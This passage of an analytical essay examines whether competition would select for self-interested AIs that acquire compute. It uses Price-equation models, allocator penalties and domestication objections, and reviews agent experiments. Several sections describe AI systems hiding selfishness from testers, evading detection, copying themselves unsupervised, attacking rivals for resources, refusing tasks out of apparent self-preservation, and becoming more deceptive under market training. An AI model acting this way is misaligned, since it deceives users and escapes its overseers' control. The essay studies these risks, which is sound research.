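So far, every machine A acquires keeps running an AI as acquisitive as A. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, can show what happens if that isn't so. Price (1970) derived it for gene frequencies in *Selection and Covariance* and pointed out that it applies to other kinds of selection. His example was a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the selection term alone gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who pass. If IQs do change, the calculation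 also needs the second term, for transmission.

Applied to compute, the symbols in the equation have these meanings:

- $z$ is 1 for a unit of compute that runs an AI of A's type and 0 for a unit that runs B's type. Its average, $\bar z$, is therefore A's share, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in that share over one period.
- $w$ is the growth factor of a unit, 1.10 for A and 1.05 for B, and $\bar w$ is the average, which is 1.075 at the start.
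- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of growth and type, or the average of $w$ times $z$ minus the product of their averages. It is positive if compute of A's type grows faster.
- $\Delta z$ is the average difference in type between a unit and the units that descend from it.
- $\mathrm{E}$ is an average over all the units that existed at the start of the period.

If A's type never changes, $\Delta z$ is zero and only the selection term is left. In the first period it is

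$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} = \frac{(0.5 \times 1.10) - (1.075 \times 0.5)}{1.075} = \frac{0.0125}{1.075} \approx 0.0116$$

so A's share rises by about 1.16 percentage points, from 50% to 51.16%.

Now suppose that in each period retraining turns 5% of A's compute into B's type. For A, $\Delta z$ is −0.05, and the transmission term is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w} = \frac{0.5 \times 1.10 \times (-0.05)}{1.075} \approx -0.0256$$

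This is a loss of 2.56 points, more than twice what A gained from growing faster, so its share falls to about 48.6%. Selection still favoured A, since a little over 51% of the compute at the end of the period descends from compute that A held at the beginning, but some of that compute no longer runs an acquisitive AI. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, likewise defines the equation's frequencies by ancestry rather than by the descendants' traits.

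Frank also explains why the equation can't predict a winner by itself. It exactly divides up a change that has occurred or been assumed, and following that change through many rounds takes further assumptions. If the growth factors and the retraining rate stay the same, A's type dwindles towards nothing when retraining converts 5% of A's compute per period. At 2% its share settles at 56%, and at 1% at 78%. It stops short of a complete takeover because A's growth advantage matters less when little of B is left to outgrow, whereas retraining keeps converting the same fraction of A's compute.

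Retraining could also make modest AIs acquisitive. If it converted 5% of each type into the other each period, A's share would settle at 60%. A would be more common than B, but it wouldn't dominate.

The acquisitive type can take nearly everything only if its losses from retraining are small compared with its growth advantage. This is a problem for Hinton's argument, which starts from a slight difference in self-interest. When A grows by a factor of 1.10 per period, its type dies out if retraining converts more than about 4.5% of its compute per period. When A grows by a factor of only 1.06, the threshold is about 0.9%. A tiny difference in self-interest could decide the contest if left undisturbed for long enough, but it is also the easiest kind to remove by accident in retraining.

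### How large a penalty stops it

An allocator, meaning whoever decides which AI gets compute, could also stop A without changing its character. Suppose that A's type is perfectly stable, but that in each period the allocator removes a fraction $p$ of A's compute and leaves it idle. A keeps pace with B when

$$1.10\,(1-p) = 1.05, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1.05}{1.10} \approx 0.045$$

so the break-even penalty is about 4.5% per period. It depends only on the ratio of the growth factors. If A's holding grew by 1.20, the allocator would have to take 12.5%.

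A penalty slightly below break-even delays A without stopping it. With a penalty of 3%, A reaches 90% after about 137 periods instead of 47, and with 4% after about 386. A delay that long might be nearly as good as stopping A if people used the time. The allocator can do better by giving the confiscated compute to B. This has the same effect on the shares as retraining A's machines into B's type, so taking about 2.3% per period is enough to hold A at half.

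These small percentages are enough only if the allocator can tell A from B. If it takes the same fraction from both, the ratio between them grows exactly as before. If it catches A in only one period out of ten, it has to remove about 37% of A's compute each time to have the same effect as taking 4.5% every period. If it acts only when A holds more than 60% of the compute, and then takes more than 4.5% per period, A's share will stay around 60%, so both types will persist with the acquisitive one in the majority.

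The penalty could also be a risk of being caught. Suppose the allocator never trims A's holding, but has a 5% chance in each period of discovering what A is doing and switching it off for good. A single AI would have about a 9% chance of lasting the 47 periods it needs to reach 90%. If the risk were 1% per period, the chance would be 62%. Many separate acquisitive AIs would be harder to stop this way, because some would probably survive.

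Acquisitiveness can put an AI at a disadvantage even if nobody is policing it. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out the normal ones. A fungus with only abnormal particles dies, so selection between fungi favours the normal particles and both kinds persist. Similarly, if an acquisitive AI took machines from the other systems in its company and the company lost business as a result, the AI could keep winning inside the company but fail to spread through the industry. The analogy doesn't establish whether customers and companies would penalise acquisitive AIs.

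### When size itself helps

None of these variants includes Hinton's premise that extra compute makes an AI smarter, and so better at getting still more. To add this, let an AI's growth factor be 1 plus 0.1 times its share of the compute, with an extra 0.01 for A because it is more acquisitive. If A's share is $x$, the growth factors are

$$w_A = 1 + 0.1x + 0.01, \qquad w_B = 1 + 0.1(1-x)$$

If A and B each start with half of the total, A grows by 6% in the first period and B by 5%. A's lead then makes it grow faster still, and it reaches 90% of the total after about 56 periods. Without this feedback, A would have taken 232 periods. So Hinton was right that the feedback can make a slight difference decisive much more quickly.

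But if A starts with 40%, it grows by 1.05 and B by 1.06. B pulls ahead, its growing lead makes A's position worse, and B holds 90% after about 55 periods. A is still the more acquisitive AI, and it loses. The dividing line is where the growth factors are equal:

$$0.1x + 0.01 = 0.1(1-x), \qquad x = 0.45$$

A wins if it starts with a share above 45% and loses if it starts below that. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such a threshold an "invasion barrier". A's extra acquisitiveness can make up for a starting deficit of up to ten percentage points (45% against 55%). The barrier would disappear only if A's bonus were at least 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the difference between the two AIs would then no longer be slight.

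Hinton's feedback therefore favours whichever AI is already large. It helps to protect a considerate AI against a selfish newcomer, but it also protects a selfish AI against kinder rivals, and people would find that mistake harder to correct as the selfish AI's share grows. To stop A's share from rising, an allocator has to remove about 0.9% of A's holding per period when A holds half of the compute, and about 8.2% when it holds 90%.

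More detailed economic models give similar results. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled a leading and a following economy with gaps in AI technology, deployment and hardware. Over a wide range of assumptions, early leads faded in some simulations, while in others the feedback passed a threshold and modest leads grew into extreme dominance. In the simulations, intervening early, while the gap was small, worked much better than intervening late. The study assumes that people can deploy AI reliably and leaves out loss of control, so it supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show that a selfish AI would pass one.

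The outcome also depends on whether the other competitors act separately or as a group. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an explicitly speculative essay, considers economies whose growth speeds up as they get larger. The largest country then outgrows the rest, unless the others trade with each other. A country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the other 75% if they act as one trading bloc. The same reasoning applies to the one acquisitive AI among 100 with equal shares. If the other 99 each rely on their own compute, their holdings grow by a factor of 1.001 and the acquisitive AI's by 1.011, so it pulls ahead. If they pool their compute and grow as one AI with 99% of the total would, their holdings grow by a factor of 1.099, faster than the acquisitive AI's.

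Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, because countries that are behind can adopt discoveries the leader had to work for. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on training techniques from American companies. Among AIs, copying would weaken a head start, but that wouldn't necessarily help people. Suppose A and B learn everything from each other, so both benefit from all the compute in the world. Their growth factors become 1.11 and 1.10 whatever their shares. A can then start at 40% and still win, though it takes about 288 periods to reach 90%. Copying removes the larger AI's protection, so the small difference in acquisitiveness decides the contest again. B avoids losing only if it also copies whatever makes A acquisitive, or if retraining or an allocator cancels A's advantage.

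Extra compute might also bring diminishing returns. In chemistry, Meszéna and Szathmáry discuss short, DNA-like molecules whose numbers grow more slowly than exponentially. The number of new copies rises with the square root of the number already present, so a molecule's percentage growth slows as it becomes common, and rare molecules aren't driven out. The result is "survival of everybody" instead of survival of the fittest. If A and B gained compute in this way, starting with equal holdings and initially growing at 10% and 5%, A's holding would approach four times B's, and its share would level off at 80%. An AI that kept adding data centers but ran short of new training data could face similar diminishing returns.

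## Would competition favour docile or cooperative AIs instead?

The calculations with A and B assume that the more acquisitive AI grows faster. This assumption might be wrong. People might give more compute to AIs that do as they are told, and AIs that cooperate might do better than AIs that grab resources.

### AIs as domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal breeding. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, sometimes with a plan and sometimes just by keeping the ones they like. Lewontin's three conditions hold on a farm as well as in the wild, but selection favours different traits. A wild animal that looks after itself and takes what food it can usually leaves more young. A dog that bites people may leave none, because its owner kills it or stops it breeding. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient this way.

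In this account, animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AIs qualify more easily, since people at OpenAI, for example, decided what to build and release after GPT-4 rather than leaving its successor to emerge from competition between models in the wild.

Hinton's example fits this test badly, since neither of his chatbots reproduces. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can change a population whose members never reproduce, if their interactions with the environment affect which variants persist. If that is right, selection could still act on how much compute each AI holds, even if a company approved every copy. People would have to control how AIs grow as well as how they reproduce to keep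 Hinton's chatbots domesticated.

Boudry and Friederich don't think competition between companies undoes domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competing suppliers would erode safety standards.

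Both industries had strict regulation as well as competition. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand it as well as they understand reactors. The examples show that competition doesn't always favour dangerous products, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because a buyer may be unable to tell that an AI is slightly too inclined to acquire resources.

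The two philosophers think selfishness could still evolve if AIs "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for things like processing time and money. This could happen by accident, or somebody could set it up deliberately. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to make more of their kind. The philosophers expect animal-like drives to appear only after many generations of such competition.

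Marvin Tong of the Phala Network has already set up a mild version of such a contest, called Spore.fun. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that each AI agent there has a market valuation based on a digital token, and can "give birth" to two others once its valuation reaches a threshold. The agents don't evolve free of human control, because people's trading and votes still influence which ones reproduce. But people can't learn much about an agent's character from its market value.

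### What breeders can get wrong

Breeders may want dangerous traits. Some have produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed lethal AIs while fully controlling their reproduction. Ordinary buyers might also favour an AI that seeks more resources. Suppose one of a company's AI advertising agents keeps asking for a bigger budget and uses it to bring in more customers. The company would probably give that agent more compute and base later agents on it. The habit of acquiring resources would then spread because it is profitable, even though nobody at the company was trying to make a selfish AI.

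In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a broader case against relying on domestication. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI development is moving towards ecosystems. Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, another version of his Quillette essay.

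One objection to comparing AI development with domestication is that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species. Farmers select animals and crops for traits like fur, milk or size, which hardly affect whether people can control them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about an AI that manages a company's cloud accounts and could rent servers.

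Müller and his co-authors also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and platforms or criminals may favour AIs that hold people's attention or evade filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs end up selfish. This is a good answer to a prediction about AIs in general, but a weaker one to Hinton, whose argument needs only one AI that is greedier than the rest and can outgrow them.

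Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. They see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people set the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving coding problems. He is right that people do the selecting, but the tests don't measure docility, so an agent that was slightly less docile and slightly better at fixing bugs would do well in them.

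An AI might also understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich call this argument nearly circular, because only an AI that is already selfish has a reason to hide it. Their objection is fair if deception is meant to explain where selfishness comes from. But Hinton's example starts with some AIs being more self-interested than others, and concealment would help explain why breeders fail to remove the selfish ones. Suppose ten out of 100 candidate models are selfish and a test catches eight of them. Only two of the remaining 92 are then selfish. But if those two passed because they are better at hiding it, the same test will catch a smaller share of the selfish models among their successors.

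Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, and that this limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. If an AI fails disastrously on one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the AI then does ten million tasks a day, it will fail disastrously about ten times a day.

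Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, and the method mostly worked, but their mistakes were also easy to survive. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, as he and Friederich mention, but they could throw the potatoes away and start again.

### What happens when AIs allocate compute

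*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how people could lose control without any AI having to seize it. For their own reasons, companies already protect their models from interference, improve them and acquire compute for them. They also delegate more and more to the models. Estep cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. He expects this process to transfer agency to AIs gradually, and perhaps completely.

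The figure is evidence that people delegate work, but deciding who gets a data center is a different kind of authority, and a company could keep it while an AI wrote all the code. People might hand over that authority too if the AI made better decisions. Estep doubts that natural selection plays much of a role, because AIs lack the large, varied populations and regular generations it usually works on, so he isn't defending Hinton's argument. But domestication protects people only if they keep allocating the resources, and he gives a plausible reason why they might not.

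If AIs did take over the allocation, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to plan their own development. They ask why a superintelligence would submit to blind selection when it could design its successors. A single superintelligence probably wouldn't submit to it, but selection could continue among several competing ones, however carefully each planned.

AIs that copied themselves in the wild would be harder to manage. Müller and his co-authors, quoted by Boudry, warn that any imperfect attempt to eliminate such AIs will favour the ones best at surviving it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Similarly, a penalty that meets the break-even level for acquisitive AIs at the start may become too small as they get better at avoiding it.

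Boudry accepts the point about resistance, and he thinks self-copying AIs will probably get loose one day. He expects docile AIs to hunt the feral ones in an arms race like the one between antivirus software and computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That seems reasonable for programs no smarter than the ones hunting them, but it is less reassuring about superintelligences. It also assumes that the docile AIs will stay docile while they compete.

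Researchers disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they say evolution didn't cause the copying. Boudry thinks the danger is much further off, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They want developers to assess whether the whole system around a model could evolve, as well as what the model itself can do. Such an assessment would suit Hinton's argument better than testing one chatbot alone, because selection depends on what the other chatbots are like.

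### LeCun's view of where drives come from

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that AIs will have the drives their designers give them. Boudry and Friederich cite a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for the argument that AIs have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because AIs didn't evolve by natural selection. Hinton wrote something similar in his autumn 2023 abstract.

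LeCun may well be right about AIs as they leave the laboratory, but his view, like Hinton's hope in that abstract, doesn't cover what competition does to them afterwards. In Hinton's two-chatbots example, designers supply the drives, as LeCun says they do. LeCun's view would block the selection argument only if every important designer left self-interest out, or if competition didn't reward it.

Eric Drexler gives a reason to think that competition won't reward power-seeking. In *The Resource Frame*, he argues that what a selection process acts on determines what persists. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms. Boudry quotes him as saying that in AI development it acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures". A training method can persist because it produces useful answers, even if the AI has no desire to survive. This describes current training well. Hinton, however,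 is imagining whole systems that compete for data centres, and if such a contest started, selection would act on those systems too.

### How selection can favour cooperation

Even without a breeder, selection doesn't always favour the greedy. One reason is kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it makes its bearers help others that carry it. A bee that dies defending its hive leaves no offspring, but its relatives survive and pass on the same tendency. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping when

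$$r\,b > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly how much more likely the recipient is to carry the trait than an average member of the population. Suppose an AI can give up ten machines so that another AI gains twelve. If the other is an exact copy in a population of different models, $r$ is close to 1 and the gift pays, because 12 is more than 10. If $r$ is one half, the benefit counts for only 6 and the gift doesn't pay. People don't carry the AI's traits at all, so kin selection gives an AI no reason to help them.

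Unrelated individuals can also cooperate through reciprocity, if they expect to meet again. Suppose two AIs each get 3 units of compute when both share and 1 when both grab, while an AI that grabs from one that shares gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single meeting, an AI gets more by grabbing. But suppose they may meet again, and one AI shares until the other grabs, then grabs at every later meeting. The other can expect $3/(1-d)$ units if it always shares, where $d$ is the chance after each meeting of another one, and $5 + d/(1-d)$ if it always grabs. Sharing is at least as good when $d$ is one half or more.

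*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* simulated populations playing games of this kind. Strategies that took account of both players' moves in the last two rounds ended up with 61% of the population, and the three that the study examined most closely could each take over a population that never cooperated. But reciprocity needs players who can keep hurting or helping each other. If one AI can take enough compute to put its rival out of business, it needn't worry about the next round. Reciprocity is therefore less stable if Hinton is right that extra compute makes an AI better at getting more.

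When groups compete, cooperators can spread overall even though freeloaders do better inside every group. Suppose one company's fleet of 100 AIs has 80 that help each other and 20 that freeload, while another company's fleet has 20 helpers and 80 freeloaders. In the first fleet, the helpers multiply by 1.8 and the freeloaders by 2. The second fleet works badly, so its helpers multiply by only 1.1 and its freeloaders by 1.2. The share of helpers falls in both fleets but rises overall from 50% to about 55%, because the first fleet grows much faster. This lasts only while the fleets stay different, and if freeloaders keep gaining inside the first fleet, its advantage eventually disappears.

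### Copies on the same side

Hinton's own account of digital intelligence suggests that some AIs would be more likely to cooperate. Copies of a model can share everything they learn, and they are as closely related as possible. If the copies acted together, the contest would be among a few groups instead of millions of agents. For example, all the copies of OpenAI's model might compete against all the copies of Google's.

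Identical copies don't necessarily have the same aims, however. Two copies of one model could represent a buyer and a seller, and each would try to get the better deal. Copies that each wanted more compute for themselves would also be rivals, even though they were identical. But groups of copies that fought among themselves would waste resources, so competition between groups would favour models whose copies work together.

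*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) offers a reason such groups might stay united. It reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, but that a lineage can reach a point where it copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. If every copy is perfect, no greedy mutant can appear and exploit the others. Perfect copying would preserve a hostile model's character as reliably as a kind one's. Selection would also have only a few groups to act on, so luck or an early lead could easily matter more than a slight difference in self-interest.

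People could watch a few groups more easily than millions of separate agents. But a group of copies that never quarrel would be much more powerful than any one of them, and their loyalty to each other need not extend to anyone else. This objection therefore does little to weaken Hinton's comparison with chimpanzees, which may even fit a few groups of cooperating copies better than two selfish chatbots.

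People would be safer if they belonged to one of the groups. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that people and AIs may come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on them as a single unit. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes how something similar happens in biology, where entities that were once independent can become parts of a new unit and share its reproductive fate. If an AI could prosper only when its human partners did, competition would favour AIs that looked after their partners.

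That would protect the partners, but no one else, and only while the AI needed them. It also might not leave them in control. Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have been extremely successful, but they can no longer live on their own.

### Could superintelligences bargain?

Rival AIs might also prefer a deal to a fight. Suppose A and B both want 100 data centers, A would win a fight 60% of the time, and the fight would destroy 20 of them. Fighting would then get A 48 data centers on average and B 32. Any split of the original 100 that gives A between 48 and 68 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. Superintelligences should be good at finding such agreements, and they might be able to prove their intentions by letting each other inspect their code.

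Bargaining can still fail if each side exaggerates its strength, or if neither can trust the other to keep its word. The second problem is worse if Hinton is right that more compute makes an AI smarter. Suppose A gets 60 data centers, becomes smarter, and can then demand 70. B may expect this and fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance. An agreement would have to limit how A uses its gains, and B would need some way to enforce that limit after A had become stronger.

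Even if the AIs struck a bargain, the more acquisitive one could still come out ahead. It might hold out for a larger share each time and buy from its rival what it would otherwise have had to seize. People's position would depend on what they could offer or threaten. If the AIs needed nothing from people, the two could divide the world's data centers peacefully and fairly between themselves and leave people with none.

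### Which premises remain

The domestication objection undercuts Hinton's unstated premise that AIs can take compute that people would otherwise allocate, but only while people still allocate it. Where buyers prefer considerate AIs and can recognise them, it also undercuts the premise that more self-interested AIs acquire more compute. It doesn't affect the premises that AIs differ in self-interest or that compute makes them smarter. The objection is also hard to sustain without the premise that an AI's character persists, because a breeder can't build up a docile line if docility disappears in each generation. Developers can instead train docility into every new model, as they largely do now, but only while they control the training. LeCun's objection rejects a premise that Hinton doesn't need, that intelligence by itself makes an AI want power.

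The cooperation objection weakens the premise that an AI gains more by acquiring compute than by cooperating. Cooperation would also leave fewer competitors, making it less certain that the most self-interested one will win. But the objection doesn't challenge the premise that whatever helps an AI beat other AIs also makes it harmful to people, and a group of AIs that trust each other would be harder to switch off than a single AI that all the others opposed.

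## What do experiments and incidents with current AI systems show?

No experiment has tested Hinton's scenario, because no superintelligences exist. Researchers have instead tested some of his premises on current language models, mostly in small simulated worlds.

These experiments involve different kinds of selection. In selection by training, a developer keeps the outputs that win and adjusts the model to produce more like them. In selection by a market, customers and companies copy the AIs that do well and drop the others. In Hinton's two-chatbots example, the AIs take the resources themselves. Researchers have observed selection by training in real models and have simulated selection by a market. No AI is known to have taken compute from a rival AI and become more capable as a result.

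*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training a single model is more like an organism's development than like evolution, and that evolution happens among whole trained models, which developers copy, modify, use to train successors, or abandon. If that is right, a training experiment can show what it takes to win, but not one kind of AI displacing another.

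### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people who chose between the messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winning one. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought. GPT-4o then checked new messages for deception and other harms.

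The checks covered five kinds of harm in each of the two models, and harm increased in nine of those ten cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. The biggest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where that share fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under the simpler training method, but only from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales, since simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from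 different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness was more robust. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

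This experiment modestly supports Hinton's unstated premise that whatever makes an AI win also makes it harmful to people. It best fits the 2026 version of his argument, in which the companies are the ones competing. The models told lies that would help a seller or a candidate, but they gained no compute by lying. The experiment therefore shows that training for success made models somewhat less honest, not that it made them more self-interested.

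OpenAI blocked one kind of selection. Its service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

### A market the agents knew nothing about

The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) resembled evolution more closely. It used populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did a calculation with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. Agents that went bankrupt were removed. Each replacement got a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

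In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents that showed less of their working paid less but made more mistakes. Average token use fell from 309 to 160 per task, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

Nobody had told the agents about the payments or the bankruptcies, and they got no feedback, so these results clearly came from sorting rather than planning. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

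The researchers also ran a version with no market, in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful. If so, selection in the token market more than offset this tendency, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

The experiment shows that competition can change a trait that nobody set out to change, which matters for Hinton's 2026 argument. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense, because the agents kept their costs low while giving useless answers. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that competition favours AIs that acquire more compute, since the winners in the token market used about half as much as the original agents. In the market where tokens were free, average use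 rose from 312 to 443, but it also rose to 383 with no market, and the difference between the two final figures wasn't significant.

The token market unrealistically paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Customers who could check the answers would soon stop paying, but many can't check, and in those cases a similar decline seems quite possible. The experiment also used only one model. The trait was easy to inherit because it was written in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a disposition stored in a model's connection strengths would survive retraining.

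Agents that understand a market may adapt to it deliberately. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. Through planning rather than selection, the agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

### Will AIs attack each other for resources?

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of a simple society. The agents ran on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used up energy as they moved around a grid, and died if they ran out. They had no assigned goal, and could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack each other.

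In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy left and no more available. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

All the attack and sharing rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were only six trials for each model. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of its six trials. Nobody told the models to attack, but the instructions said that agents could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, so the models didn't have to think of it themselves.

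Adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect genuine survival instincts. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, because a strong instinct shouldn't weaken so much when the agent is told it is in a game. GPT-4o may have been playing the character the scene seemed to call for, which would support the objection that a model's self-interest is fiction. With six trials, the change could also be luck. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

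In another test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure and warned that it would have to cross poison, which would soon kill it. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both cases. The refusals may show self-preservation, but an agent that expected to die before it reached the treasure could also have refused because the task looked impossible, which would be a simple case of the subgoal argument.

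The evidence here most strongly supports the premise that AIs differ. Given the same instructions and shortage, some models attacked and others shared. The paper says that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so how a developer trains a model may matter more than its size. By late 2026 all these models were at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

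The kind of competition also seems to affect how often AI agents attack. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes another simulated world in which agents were not told how to behave. Attacks made up 9–14% of their actions when they had to compete to survive, but stopped completely when all of them survived and competed for mates instead. Hinton's contest for data centers could resemble either case, depending on whether the losing AI expects to be deleted or only to stay small.

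Neither simulation reproduces the feedback in Hinton's argument. The energy an agent gains from a successful attack keeps it alive and lets it reproduce, but doesn't make it smarter.

### Selection over many generations

An early experiment on whether selection makes language models more cooperative had different results for different models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. The richest half survived each generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

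Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it sometimes grew and then collapsed. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold to grow. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but one would fit the theoretical result that the winner can depend on the initial shares.

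Selection may not explain all of this. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have shifted the strategies in different directions when rewriting them. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. Since every agent in a run used the same model, Claude never had to compete with GPT-4o.

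Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let different models compete. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for three games. Half the strategies followed a "Collective" instruction to favour the group, and half followed a "Selfish" instruction to favour the agent itself. The researchers then simulated 512 users, who compared results and tended to copy the model and instruction of users who had done better.

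In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone gets an equal share. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that runs out if they take too much. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total result and 100% for the best.

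| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups, and almost everyone ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, and users copied their successful strategies. The payoffs in the public goods game also explain part of the difference. An agent that contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses more by contributing in the larger group.

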